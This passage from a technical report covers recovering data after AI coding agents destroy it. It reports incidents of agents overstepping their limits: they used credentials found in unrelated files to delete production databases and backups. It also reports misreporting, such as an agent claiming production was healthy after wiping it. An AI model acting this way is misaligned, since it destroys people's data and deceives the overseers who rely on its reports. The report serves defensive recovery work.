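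Nakajima's demonstration researches three companies and produces 671 events, with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. Two runs gave identical logs, but all the responses came from prepared files, so the demonstration shows that the replay mechanism works but not how well it works with a live model. Nakajima reports no benchmark results. ActiveGraph also has no snapshots yet, so it has to replay every run from the beginning, even one with a million events.

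*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name, developed at Amazon. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about a program. A single process writes each agent's log and stores every planned action there before starting it. L3M computes the conversation that the model receives by processing the log's entries in order, an operation called a fold. To rewind a conversation to an earlier point, L3M adds an entry that withdraws the entries after that point, without deleting them.

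L3M also saves a file's old contents before its file tool changes the file, so a rewind can restore it. Eisenach and colleagues proved that this works for any saved edit, assuming the version control system Git returns exactly the data it stored. Their experiments used 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, to measure how many tasks agents could solve and how much it cost to review the agents' actions. None of the experiments reported for the four projects began with damaged data and tried to repair it.

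### Requests and observed results

How much an event is worth as evidence depends on who wrote it, and on whether it contains a request or an observed result. The shop's 14:12 deletion could appear in a log in any of these forms:

| Event | Who writes it | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| "I removed 300 duplicate orders" | The harness, copying the agent's text | What the agent said |
| Run the clean-up script | The harness, before the call | What the agent requested |
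| The script printed "Removed 300 duplicate orders" | The harness, after the call | What the script printed |
| 1,200 rows deleted | The database | How many rows the command removed |

OpenHands would store the script's incorrect message as an observation. The database returned the true count, 1,200, only to the script, which printed a different number. A tool result is therefore only as accurate as the tool's reporting, and the most reliable event comes from the program that made the change, in this case the database.

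Replaying an inaccurate log reproduces its errors. Suppose the shop's log contained deletion events for only the 300 duplicates, because the system had written them from the agent's report. Every replay to 15:00 would give 4,850 orders. Strict replay in ActiveGraph would not catch the error, because it compares new events with stored ones and does not check the live database. The staff would discover the 900 missing orders only by comparing the replayed list with the database, which has 3,950.

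A request without a result is ambiguous in another way, because the tool may never have run, may have failed, or may have succeeded just before the harness crashed. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that L3M has this limit because carrying out an action and storing its result are separate operations. The search for unmatched actions in OpenHands can list these cases, but someone has to resolve each one by checking with the service that received the request.

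A log meant to support repairs should contain an entry from before each action and another from after it. Without the earlier entry, a crash can leave a change that the log doesn't record. This can happen in ESAA because its orchestrator writes files before it appends the events, although its stated principle is to log an event before any irreversible effect.

The two entries also need a shared identifier, so that investigators can match them when several calls run at once. Kainan and Hershman include one in their log format for coding agents (*Agentic process evidence*, 2026). They point out that even a full session log does not show the outcome of the work, so their design adds a signed statement that links the session logs to the resulting commit, a saved version of the code. They describe the design but do not report on its use.

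### Changes that bypass the event store

Fowler says the key to event sourcing is that every change goes through an event. An agent with a shell can easily break this rule, because one command can rewrite thousands of files without adding an event for any of them. An agent might also find a second credential, such as a database password in a settings file, and connect directly to the order database, in which case the event store would receive nothing.

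Recovery depends on whether the shop treats the event log or the database as its official data. Fowler allows for either. Suppose the log is official and the agent deletes the 1,200 orders directly from the stored list that the website reads. Rebuilding the list from the log brings back all 1,200 orders and keeps the 150 new ones, for a total of 5,150. The staff then only have to remove the 300 duplicates again. But the log cannot show who deleted the orders, and the staff may not think to rebuild the list until a customer complains.

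If the database is the official record and the log exists only for audits, the same deletion makes the two disagree. The log might still contain the lost orders, but the staff could not assume the log was right wherever the two differed, because other programs may have made legitimate changes directly in the database.

Removing the shell would close one of these gaps, but agents would solve fewer tasks. L3M can undo changes made with its file tools but not the effects of a shell command. In a test by Eisenach and colleagues, L3M's agents with a shell solved 41.7% of the Terminal-Bench tasks in at least one of three attempts. With only tools whose effects L3M could reverse or had limited in advance, they solved 27.0%. The test was small and L3M was not yet tuned for such work, since Claude Code solved 59.5% of the same tasks with its permission checks turned off. Still, losing about a third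 of the solved tasks would be a serious drawback for many users.

### An event-sourced conversation

A platform can use event sourcing and still be unable to restore any files. In OpenHands, the events make up the conversation between the user, the model and the tools. The tools change ordinary files and databases, and the log contains only what the tools returned. Eisenach and colleagues say that what L3M recovers after a crash is the conversation.

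The gap is widest in *ESAA-Conversational* (dos Santos Filho, 2026), a later system by the same author as ESAA. It gives several coding agents a shared log so that one can take over from another. In its development log, 562 of 570 events were turns of conversation. The system deliberately leaves out tool calls, so a new agent can learn what the previous one had decided, but nobody can use the log to list the files that agent changed.

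Restoring only the conversation can cause new damage. If the staff returned the shop agent's conversation to 14:11, the agent would continue as if the 1,200 orders were still there. The Gemini CLI agent made a similar mistake when it kept acting on files it had already destroyed.

To use event sourcing for the orders themselves, the shop would have to change its order software so that every program, including the agent's scripts, changes orders only by adding events. Fowler writes that many developers find this style awkward, and that some of its benefits, such as correcting a past event and recalculating everything after it, are very hard to add to a system built without event sourcing. A shop that already keeps its orders in ordinary tables will usually do better with the database's transaction log and regular copies of the data, since neither requires it to rewrite its software.

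## Snapshots the agent cannot reach

A snapshot is a copy of a system's state at one moment. The shop can take snapshots without changing how its software stores orders, because a separate program can copy the tables as they are. The copy doesn't depend on what the agent reported or what the harness logged. But it helps only if it includes the data the agent damaged, and only if the agent didn't destroy the copy too.

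### Four ways to make a snapshot

The simplest method is to copy every file. The time and storage this takes grow with the total amount of data, even if almost nothing has changed since the last copy. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) puts the time to copy an agent's working folder at between 0.1 and 10 seconds.

Copy-on-write is faster. After a snapshot, the storage system leaves existing blocks alone and writes each change to a new block, so only the changed blocks take up extra space. Btrfs and LVM, two Linux storage tools, can make such a snapshot in 10 to 100 milliseconds. But the snapshot and the live data share every unchanged block, so losing the disk means losing both.

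Many coding agents use a shadow Git repository, a second repository that the harness keeps so that its snapshots don't clutter the project's own history. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how two agents do this. Hermes saves the project before it writes to a file or runs a command that it recognises as destructive. Cline saves the project after file changes and terminal commands. By default, Hermes skips any file larger than 10 MB, which could easily include a small company's database.

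The most complete method saves an image of a running sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent works. E2B, a company that rents out sandboxes, briefly pauses the sandbox and copies its files and memory, including any running programs. According to E2B, this takes about four seconds per gigabyte.

### What a restore leaves out

The recovery boundary is the set of things a restore puts back. Wu and colleagues examined 12 systems for saving and restoring agents and found three kinds of boundary.

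| Recovery boundary | What a restore puts back | What it leaves out | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework state | The conversation, progress through the task and intermediate results | Files, running programs and outside services | LangGraph, CrewAI |
| Workspace files | Files in the project folder, sometimes with part of the conversation | Running programs, installed software, files elsewhere and outside services | Hermes, Cline |
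| Whole machine | The sandbox's files, memory and running programs | Outside services | E2B |

If the shop's order database runs on a separate machine, none of these would restore any orders. The shop needs a snapshot of the database itself.

A wide boundary can also restore too much. If the database ran inside the agent's sandbox, replacing the sandbox with an image from 14:00 would lose the 150 new orders, as would any full restore to that time. E2B avoids this by restoring an image as a new sandbox and leaving the original running. The staff could open the old image next to the live system and copy only the orders they need.

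### Keeping files and running programs in step

Some harnesses, including SWE-agent and OpenHands, reset the project's files with Git but leave running programs as they are. Suppose an agent edits a settings file, a server loads the new settings, and someone then rolls back the files. The server still has the new settings in memory, so its behavior doesn't match the files on disk. It might also write the rejected settings back to the file. Restoring a program's memory but leaving newer files in place can cause a similar mismatch.

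Without a copy of a program's memory, the only way to return the program to its earlier state is to restart it and repeat everything it did. Dong and colleagues found that this took 14.2 seconds on average. Copying the files took 4% of that time, and restarting the agent and repeating its actions took the rest.

Their system, DeltaBox, saves files and memory together:

1. It waits until the agent has finished an action and is waiting for the model's reply, so that no file is half-written.
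2. It makes the layer that holds recent file changes read-only and adds an empty layer on top. Later changes go into the new layer.
3. It makes a frozen copy of the agent's process. The copy shares memory with the original, and the system duplicates only the parts that change afterwards. A second copy goes to disk in the background.
4. It makes the checkpoint available for restoring only when the files and the process are both in place.

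To restore a checkpoint, DeltaBox stops the current process, switches back to the old file layers and starts a new process from the frozen copy. The new process receives no commands until the files are ready.

This was tested on searches for bug fixes, in which an agent tries several approaches and often returns to an earlier point. Each search involved about 26 checkpoints and 28 restores. The table gives average times in milliseconds.

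| System | Save | Restore |
|---|---|---|
| Copying files and repeating actions | 313 (once per search) | 14,221 |
| CubeSandbox | 840 | 644 |
| E2B, on the researchers' own machine | 1,072 | 425 |
| DeltaBox | 10.8 | 1.9 |

DeltaBox's 10.8 milliseconds of work doesn't delay the agent, because it happens while the model is replying. If DeltaBox has already discarded the frozen process to free memory, restoring from disk takes 9.3 milliseconds. These speeds are possible because each step changes little, on average 0.005% of the file data and 12.2% of the memory.

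At this speed, a harness could take a checkpoint after every action. But Dong and colleagues built DeltaBox for searching and training models, and it has gaps as a defence against accidents. It doesn't cover files outside the task's project folder, and it can't undo a change to a remote database. It also stores its file layers and process images on the virtual machine's own disk, so anything that destroys the machine destroys the checkpoints too.

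### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS lost its database and backups this way. The company makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

An agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a test version of the live system. When it hit a credential mismatch, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at the hosting company Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume with a single request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to control the service. The volume held the production database and its backups, because Railway stored a volume's backups on the volume itself.

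Abdelwahab gave Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both accounts include the same deletion request, so the central fact doesn't rest on the written confession Crane obtained from the agent. In both, the API required no confirmation. Railway's dashboard would have delayed the same deletion by 48 hours, but the API carried it out at once.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with limited access. Crane, who had created the token to manage web domains, wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab says that tokens limited to one workspace or project were available, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

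Reports differ on the date of the deletion. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) carries the date April 27. Crane's post puts the deletion on a Friday afternoon, the day after a Railway announcement of April 23, which makes it April 24. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also gives April 24.

They also differ on the outcome, mostly because it changed over the weekend. On Saturday, Crane wrote that the newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. Customers were arriving to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover anything else. The OECD's summary, which reports a 30-hour outage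 and significant data loss, fits this stage of events.

On April 27, Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had reported the data recovered, but did not say how much. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes the post and describes the restoration as "apparently in full". Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the wait at two days. Abdelwahab, whose company had the most to gain from a full recovery, said that PocketOS had all its data again. This is probably true, since Crane welcomed the news, but neither published a count of the recovered records. PocketOS would also have had to merge the recovered database with whatever its customers had entered since Friday.

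Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer, and that the API call had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. A reply in the support thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* attributes the recovery to a snapshot Railway kept as a safeguard.

Customers could hardly have planned around that safeguard. On April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer lost a volume to the same kind of API call. In the thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. The customer in the DROP SCHEMA thread had deleted a set of tables and asked for the same help as PocketOS, but was told the two cases were very different because PocketOS had lost a whole volume. By that reasoning, the shop would get no help either, since its volume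 would be intact and only rows would be missing.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and now delays the deletion of backups too.

DataTalks.Club, which runs free online courses, lost and recovered its data in a similar way in early 2026. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, wrote that Claude Code ran `terraform destroy`, a command that removes everything a project has set up in the cloud, and deleted the live database on Amazon's cloud service along with its automatic snapshots. Amazon's support staff found another snapshot that did not appear in Grigorev's console and restored the database from it about a day later. In both cases, the customer's visible backups disappeared with the data, but the provider happened to have a copy that the agent's credential could not delete.

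### Conditions of independence

An organization can keep snapshots that the agent cannot reach, so that recovery doesn't depend on luck. The snapshots need their own credentials, a separate failure domain, a schedule that the agent doesn't control, a period during which nobody can delete them, and regular test restores.

The credentials matter most, and the shop has to consider every credential an agent could find, not only the ones it was given. The PocketOS token was in a file unrelated to the agent's task. It is safer to have a separate backup machine connect to the database, read the data and store copies using a credential that exists only on that machine. An agent that searched the shop's servers would then find nothing that could delete the copies.

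A failure domain is the set of things that one error, command or credential can destroy together. PocketOS had its data and backups in one volume, but separate volumes would not have been enough if the same token could delete both. Even separate data centres may not be enough. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) describes how Google deleted the systems of a fund worth $124 billion. Replication to other regions didn't stop the deletion, and the fund kept its data only because it had a backup with another company. Replication is also a poor substitute for snapshots because it copies deletions along with every other change.

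The snapshot schedule should run outside the harness. Hermes takes a snapshot before commands that it recognises as destructive, but it might not recognise a clean-up script with a harmless name. An agent that can edit the schedule might switch it off. Snapshots that the harness takes before each action shouldn't be the only copies, but they are still worth having because they are taken closer to the time of the damage than hourly ones.

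Barring deletion for a fixed period protects the copies even if an agent obtains a credential that would otherwise let it delete them. Strunk and colleagues proposed an early design in *Self-Securing Storage* (2000), which assumed that an intruder might control the whole computer. The storage device ran its own software and kept old versions of all data for a set time. The computer could write new versions but had no ordinary command to erase old ones early. An intruder could still try to fill the device with useless versions, so the design needed spare space and a way to detect unusual activity.

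The period has to be longer than it takes to notice damage. Crane noticed the deletion within minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have been plenty, but missing rows can go unnoticed for much longer. Railway's *Backups* lists daily copies kept for six days, weekly copies for 27 days and monthly copies for 89 days. If nobody noticed a deletion for ten days, every daily copy made before the deletion would be gone.

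Railway warns in its guide to Postgres backups that restoring a backup removes any newer ones. Someone who restores too old a backup could therefore destroy a better one, so the newer backups are worth saving elsewhere first.

A backup that nobody has restored may not work. In the support thread *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, a customer's backups were intact, but every restore created a volume that never connected to the database, and Railway's system then deleted it. A useful test is to load the latest snapshot on an isolated machine, start the database and compare its contents with what the shop expects.

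The Swedish broadcaster TV4 also lost a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge* because a backup failed. The case became known as an AI incident on weak evidence. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) repeated a claim from the newspaper Aftonbladet's unnamed sources that the production company had let an AI agent into its server and that the agent deleted the edited episodes. TV4 confirmed a technical breakdown but said it knew nothing about any AI involvement. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 then investigated and blamed human error, with no AI involved. TV4 had commissioned the show, so its finding isn't fully independent, but it is stronger evidence than an anonymous claim. The raw footage survived, and editors have to cut the season again for a launch in 2027.

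### Comparing two snapshots of the shop's orders

Suppose that a separate machine takes a snapshot of the shop's orders every hour. The 14:00 snapshot has 5,000 orders and the 15:00 snapshot has 3,950. The totals differ by 1,050, which understates the damage because new orders make up for some of the deleted ones. Comparing the order numbers gives the real figures:

- Orders in the 14:00 snapshot but not the 15:00 one: 1,200
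- Orders in the 15:00 snapshot but not the 14:00 one: 150
- Check: 5,000 − 1,200 + 150 = 3,950

The staff should also compare the contents of the 3,800 orders that appear in both, in case the agent changed a price or an address without deleting anything.

This comparison shows that 1,200 orders existed at 14:00 and were gone by 15:00, so the agent's report of 300 removed duplicates was incomplete. It also supplies the full contents of every missing order. Once the staff have worked out which 900 were genuine, they can copy those into the live database without knowing when the deletion happened, and keep all 150 new orders.

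But the comparison can't establish who deleted the orders, because an employee's mistake would leave the same two snapshots. It also can't show when in the hour they were deleted, and it contains no trace of the 40 emails.

Comparing two snapshots also misses anything created and removed between them. If customers had placed 160 orders during the hour and the agent had deleted ten of them, the comparison would still show 150 additions. The ten customers would be waiting for goods that the shop had no record of selling.

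The size of this blind spot depends on the interval. If snapshots are T minutes apart and an order exists for L minutes, where L is less than T, the chance that no snapshot includes it is:

chance of missing it = 1 − L/T

This assumes that the order could arrive at any point between snapshots. The table applies the formula to an order deleted seven minutes after it was placed. It also shows what each interval would reveal about the 14:12 deletion if new orders arrive at a steady rate.

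| Interval | Snapshots around the deletion | Orders missing | Orders added | Chance of missing a seven-minute order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 14:00 and 15:00 | 1,200 | 150 | 88% |
| 20 minutes | 14:00 and 14:20 | 1,200 | 50 | 65% |
| 10 minutes | 14:10 and 14:20 | 1,200 | 25 | 30% |

Shorter intervals also make the differences easier to interpret. With one snapshot a day, the 1,200 deletions would be mixed with every cancellation and correction the staff made that day. But even at short intervals, snapshots can miss some changes made between them. To capture those, the shop needs the database's own log of changes, which also lets it restore the data to an exact moment.

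## Point-in-time recovery of databases

Most databases already log the changes made between snapshots. In a write-ahead log, the database records each change before altering the files that hold the tables. Point-in-time recovery restores an older full copy of the database and replays this log up to a chosen moment, such as just before a deletion at 14:12.

The log exists mainly to help the database survive a crash. When a customer places an order, the server writes the change to the log and confirms the order once the log entry is on disk. It updates the table's data files later. Postgres Pro's *Write-Ahead Logging (WAL)* states that a change may reach the data files only after its log entry has reached permanent storage. If the power fails in between, the server restarts and repeats any logged changes missing from the data files.

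Point-in-time recovery uses the same calculation as event sourcing, but the shop doesn't have to rewrite its order software. The write-ahead log is also harder to bypass, because it records changes made by an agent that connects directly to the database.

### Restoring to a chosen moment in PostgreSQL

According to PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)*, an administrator has to prepare by making base backups and archiving the log.

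A base backup is a copy of all the server's data files. The shop can make one while customers are placing orders, because the replay corrects any mismatch between files copied at different times. An export from `pg_dump`, PostgreSQL's ordinary export tool, can't serve as a base backup because it lacks information that the replay needs.

Archiving means copying the log elsewhere before the server reuses the space. PostgreSQL writes the log in segments, normally of 16 MB, and copies each full one with a command that the administrator sets. A small shop's database could take hours to fill a segment, and until then the segment's contents would exist only on the server. The administrator can set a time limit for closing a segment, and a minute or so is reasonable according to PostgreSQL's documentation. Closing a segment early doesn't make it smaller, so a one-minute limit can produce up to 1,440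 segments a day, or about 23 GB before compression.

PostgreSQL's written procedure replaces the damaged database. After damage by an agent, it's usually better to leave the live server running and carry out the restore on a second machine:

1. Copy the latest base backup that finished before the damage to the new machine. A backup that was still running at that moment won't work.
2. Copy any log segments that the live server hasn't archived yet.
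3. Tell the new server where to find the archive and where to stop, and create a file named `recovery.signal`.
4. Start the server, which reads the segments in order and applies the changes up to the stopping point.
5. Inspect the data while customers are still locked out.
6. Switch the shop over to the new server, or copy the missing rows back to the old one.

Recovery can stop at a time, a transaction number, a position in the log, or a named marker that someone placed in the log earlier. The server can pause there. If it has stopped too early, the staff can set a later target and continue, according to postgresqlco.nf, a reference site for PostgreSQL's settings. If it has gone too far, they have to start again from the base backup, so it makes sense to choose an earlier target when the right time is uncertain.

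By default, the replay includes the transaction that the administrator names as the target. If the shop's staff enter the deletion's transaction number and keep this default, the restored copy will be missing the 1,200 orders.

When a recovery finishes, PostgreSQL starts a new timeline, a separate series of log files with a new number in their names. The new files don't overwrite the old ones, so someone who restored to the wrong moment can return to the original history and pick a later point, which Replit's restore doesn't allow. They have to specify the original timeline, because the replay follows the newest one by default. Fercot, a backup specialist, warns in the talk *PostgreSQL Recovery Targets* (2023) that file names give the timeline number in hexadecimal. An administrator who sees `00000011`, which means timeline 17, and types 11 into the settings gets timeline 11 instead.

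MySQL offers the same kind of recovery. An administrator restores a full backup and replays the binary log, MySQL's list of changes, up to a chosen time or position.

### Three ways to restore the shop's orders

At 15:00 the shop has 3,950 orders. The table compares three repairs.

| Method | Orders afterwards | New orders lost | The 300 duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the live database with the 14:00 snapshot | 5,000 | 150 | Return |
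| Replace it with a replay to just before the 14:12 deletion | 5,030 | 120 | Return |
| Replay to the same moment on a second machine and copy back the 900 genuine orders | 4,850 | 0 | Stay deleted |

The staff could also copy the 900 orders from the 14:00 snapshot, but the replay includes the changes from the following 12 minutes. If a customer corrected a delivery address at 14:05, the snapshot would bring back the old address. The log also covers orders that existed only between two snapshots. A replay to 14:26 would recover an order placed at 14:20 and deleted at 14:27.

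Restoring on a second machine takes more space. PostgreSQL can restore only a whole cluster, meaning every database on the server, so the machine needs room for all of them even if the agent damaged only one table. The replay also takes time. If the last base backup finished at 02:00, the server has to replay more than 12 hours of log to reach 14:12. During the replay, the shop can keep selling, but it can't ship the 900 missing orders.

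### Finding the time of the deletion

The agent's report didn't say when it deleted the orders. Fercot demonstrates how to find such a time in the write-ahead log, using a test database in which he deleted every row of one table. He read the log with `pg_waldump`, a program that prints it in readable form. The shop's staff could do the same:

1. Ask the database for the three numbers that identify the order table in the log.
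2. List the log entries for that table. Each deleted row has an entry with a transaction number, so 1,200 deletions would appear under one number.
3. Look up the entry that committed this transaction, which includes the time.

In Fercot's test, the deletions belonged to transaction 176701, which committed at 14:29:05.708534. The staff can use the transaction number as the recovery target, which avoids any doubt about orders placed in the same second. PostgreSQL's recovery chapter says no tools can identify the right transaction with any accuracy. Fercot's demonstration suggests that this claim is out of date, at least for large deletions that stand out in the log.

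The entries give each deleted order's position, such as row 190 of block 56, but not its contents. The orders are still in those positions on a copy restored to just before the deletion, so the staff can look up exactly what the transaction removed. Comparing snapshots can't separate these orders from others deleted in the same hour.

The write-ahead log is much less useful for finding out who made a change. The entries in Fercot's example contain no user name, and PostgreSQL's *pg_waldump* can filter by transaction, table and position but not by user. To identify the credential, the staff need the server's separate statement log, which recorded the clean-up script's command at 14:12:07.318 under the name `shop_agent`. If a transaction with 1,200 deletions committed moments later and no other session was deleting orders, the match between the command and the transaction is convincing. If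 statement logging was off, the shop can establish what happened and when, but not which credential was used.

Only the user who installed the server can run `pg_waldump`, which usually rules out customers of a managed service. They can instead find the time to recover to by trial and error. The harness's log shows that the run took place between 14:00 and 14:40, so the staff restore a copy to 14:20, check whether the orders are there, and halve the remaining interval each time. Six restores narrow 40 minutes to less than one. This could be slow with a large database, and a statement log would give the time immediately.

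### How recovery can fail

Recovery needs an unbroken log. If the archive command reports an error, PostgreSQL keeps the log segment and tries again. The waiting segments may eventually fill the disk and shut the server down, but the shop wouldn't lose any committed orders. A command that wrongly reports success does more harm, because PostgreSQL then reuses the segment's space. People may not notice the missing segment until they need it. In Fercot's example of a recovery with one segment missing, the server stopped with an error. Versions before 13 would open the database to users even though recovery had not reached the target.

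An agent with administrator rights over the database could create such a gap while trying to help. If asked to deal with a full disk, it might replace the archive command with one that does nothing and reports success, which doesn't require a restart. It could also reduce the log to its `minimal` level. That does require a restart, and PostgreSQL warns that it makes earlier base backups unusable for point-in-time recovery. An agent that only edits orders doesn't need permission to change either setting.

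The archive needs the same separation from the agent as the snapshots do, or one deletion could destroy it along with the database, as happened to PocketOS's visible backups. The archive command runs under the same operating-system user as the database server, so an agent that gains access to this user can also use the command's storage credential. That credential should allow adding files but not replacing or deleting them.

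Old backups take up space, so at some point the shop will delete them. To restore to 14:12, it needs a base backup from before then and every log segment since that backup began. Suppose the shop deletes all backups and segments after R days and makes a base backup every b days. The period it can always go back is:

guaranteed recovery window = R − b

An organization that makes daily base backups and stores them for seven days has a recovery window of six days. If it makes them weekly instead, the window can shrink to zero, because the organization may delete the old backup just after making a new one and then have no earlier backup to restore from.

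Incremental backups make it riskier to delete old backups. An incremental backup saves space by storing only the blocks that changed since an earlier backup, so restoring it requires the earlier one too. PostgreSQL doesn't track which backups are still needed to restore later ones, so an agent told to remove old files could make a recent backup useless.

Managed services limit how far back and how precisely their customers can restore a database, and the limits differ between Replit and Railway, the hosts in the earlier incidents. Replit can restore to any second, but by default only within the past seven days, so it could not recover the shop's missing orders if the shop noticed the loss after ten days. Railway would still have a weekly copy from before the deletion, but that copy could be up to a week older than the deletion and would lack any orders placed in between. Customers who need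 both precision and a longer history have to extend the window where the service allows it, or store additional copies themselves.

Even a complete log leaves out data that the database doesn't hold. Many applications keep uploaded files in separate storage and put only the files' addresses in the database. If an agent deletes an invoice from storage, restoring the database brings back a link to a file that no longer exists. The log also omits changes to PostgreSQL's configuration files, which include the rules for who can connect.

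Some backup products for Supabase, a service that hosts PostgreSQL databases, copy uploaded files as well as the database. ReviveDB (2026) saves the files and login data at the same recovery point as the database. BackupDrill (2026) can include the files, but it copies only the database's main schema (a named group of tables) unless the user adds others. It makes its copies with `pg_dump`, and the log can't be replayed from such copies, so it can return a database only to the moment of each copy. But it keeps the copies in storage that the customer controls.

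Both products test each backup by restoring it to a temporary database. BackupDrill checks that every table is present and that tables which held data aren't empty. ReviveDB also compares rows, columns and access rules with the original, since a restore can have the right number of rows but lack a rule that protected them. These descriptions come from the vendors' announcements.

### One command and two accounts

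Two incidents published in July 2026 involved the same mistake with the same command, but the agents gave opposite accounts of what they had done. The command, `prisma migrate diff`, compares a database's structure with a project's migrations, the files that list past changes to that structure. It may need to replay the migrations in a scratch database, called a shadow database. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), a post on Prisma's blog, explains that Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. In both incidents, the agent gave the address of the production database as the shadow database.

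In *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, Wisp, a blogging software company, describes how Claude Code wiped its production database. Claude Code had picked up the production password from a settings file left over from earlier work. After the wipe, it reported that production was "completely healthy" and that it had only read data. The team discovered the problem when returning users got new, empty accounts.

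The investigators began with the database's statistics. PostgreSQL had counted almost no deleted rows and had no size estimates for the tables, which meant that something had dropped and recreated them. Prisma's list of completed migrations was missing, but a schema that Prisma didn't manage was intact. These signs pointed to a Prisma command. The investigators searched nearly 2,000 session files and found that the agent had run one at 14:32:39. The first new user row dated from 14:33:51, 72 seconds later.

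Wisp treats this match as certain. The user row shows that the tables were empty by 14:33:51, but the exact time of the wipe comes only from the session file, which was an ordinary file on a developer's computer. Wisp concedes that the file survived by luck. A write-ahead log would have given the time independently, but a recreated table has a new number in the log, so the investigators would have needed to get the old number from a restored copy first.

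Wisp suggests that replaying a log might restore deleted rows, but that restoring a dropped table requires a backup. In PostgreSQL, point-in-time recovery requires both a base backup and the log, whether rows were deleted or a table was dropped. The recovery chapter of its documentation uses a dropped table as its example.

The other agent admitted the damage, in a case that the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* dates to July 28. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, on the Russian security site SecurityLab, that a developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the Supabase database behind a personal website and let it run commands and repair the database's structure unsupervised. About ten minutes later, the database was empty. Within minutes of running the command that emptied it, the agent said that it had to stop and check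 for damage, and then that it had destroyed the database and was to blame.

The command had reset all 22 tables, which held nearly 130 entries about software tools, 21 comparison settings, user accounts and reviews. Prisma had rebuilt empty tables from outdated migrations. Two tables, for blog posts and access keys, were missing entirely because the old migrations didn't include them.

The quick, correct admission saved the developer an investigation like Wisp's, but it contained none of the lost rows. Antipov writes that the developer recovered only part of the data from backups and more from other sources, then had to rebuild the site and refill the database. According to the AI Incident Database, most of the content was eventually recovered or rebuilt. Both accounts rely on the developer's own posts, and neither includes the age of the backups or whether point-in-time recovery was available.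 With a base backup and an unbroken log, the developer could have restored all 22 tables to their state just before the command, including the two that the migrations left out.

A user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, was in a similar position. In *Critical Bug Report*, a post on Google's developer forum, the user writes that an agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro wiped a Supabase database. When asked, the agent said it had been trying to reset an administrator's password and had deleted all the tables by mistake. The user had only a few active clients and was recovering their information by hand.

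## Repairing the damage and resuming work

The shop now has ways to find the deletion and copies that contain the missing orders. The staff still have to use them in a sensible order, because a rollback can erase evidence, and an agent with working credentials can keep changing data during the repair. This procedure avoids both problems:

1. Freeze the agent's credentials.
2. Save the logs, the conversation and the damaged data somewhere the agent can't reach.
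3. Build a timeline from independent sources.
4. Mark where the sources conflict.
5. List every affected row, file and message.
6. Choose what to undo and what to keep.
7. Carry out the repair on a copy.
8. Verify the result, first on the copy and then on the live system.
9. Resume work.

### Stopping the agent and saving the evidence

Ending the agent's session doesn't always stop its work. The agent may have left a scheduled script behind, or it may have found a second credential, as the PocketOS agent did. The staff should disable every credential the agent used or could have read, and check its machine for scheduled jobs. If the agent shares a database credential with the shop's website, disabling that credential also stops sales, which is another reason to give the agent a separate one.

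A service may still carry out a request that it accepted before the staff disabled the credential. Some services check permission only when they accept a request, while others check when the action takes effect (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*). If the shop's mail service checks only on acceptance, an email that the agent scheduled for 16:00 will go out unless the staff cancel it there.

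The staff should save the damaged order table along with the logs, because the table contains the 150 new orders. They should start with any logs that a service will soon delete.

### A timeline with the conflicts marked

For the shop, the timeline might look like this:

| Time | Event | Source | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The run begins | Harness's log and proxy | None |
| 14:12:07 | `shop_agent` sends a command to delete orders | Database's statement log | None |
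| 14:12 | One transaction deletes 1,200 orders | Write-ahead log | The script's output and the agent's report both give 300 |
| 14:20 | The agent's machine connects to the mail service | Kernel log | The report mentions no emails |
| 14:20 | The mail service accepts 40 messages | Mail service's log | The report mentions no emails |
| 14:40 | The run ends | Harness's log and proxy | None |

When sources conflict, the staff should normally trust the program that carried out the action, which here is the database. The hourly snapshots confirm its count of 1,200. If they showed 1,205 missing orders, the staff would have to look for another cause for the other five. If nobody can settle a conflict, the staff should keep the disputed items on the list as possibly damaged.

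The clocks on different machines can disagree, which may put events in the wrong order. The staff can correct for this by finding an event that appears in two logs, such as the script's connection to the database, and comparing its two recorded times.

The affected items include the 1,200 orders and the 40 emails, but may also include other work that depended on the missing orders. For example, if the warehouse printed a packing list at 14:30, that list would still be missing the 900 genuine orders after they were restored.

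### Rewind, repair and replay

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built an undo system for people who run email servers. It has three steps:

1. Rewind: restore the server's entire storage to a time before the damage.
2. Repair: fix the cause in any way necessary, even by replacing the mail software.
3. Replay: repeat the users' later requests on the repaired server.

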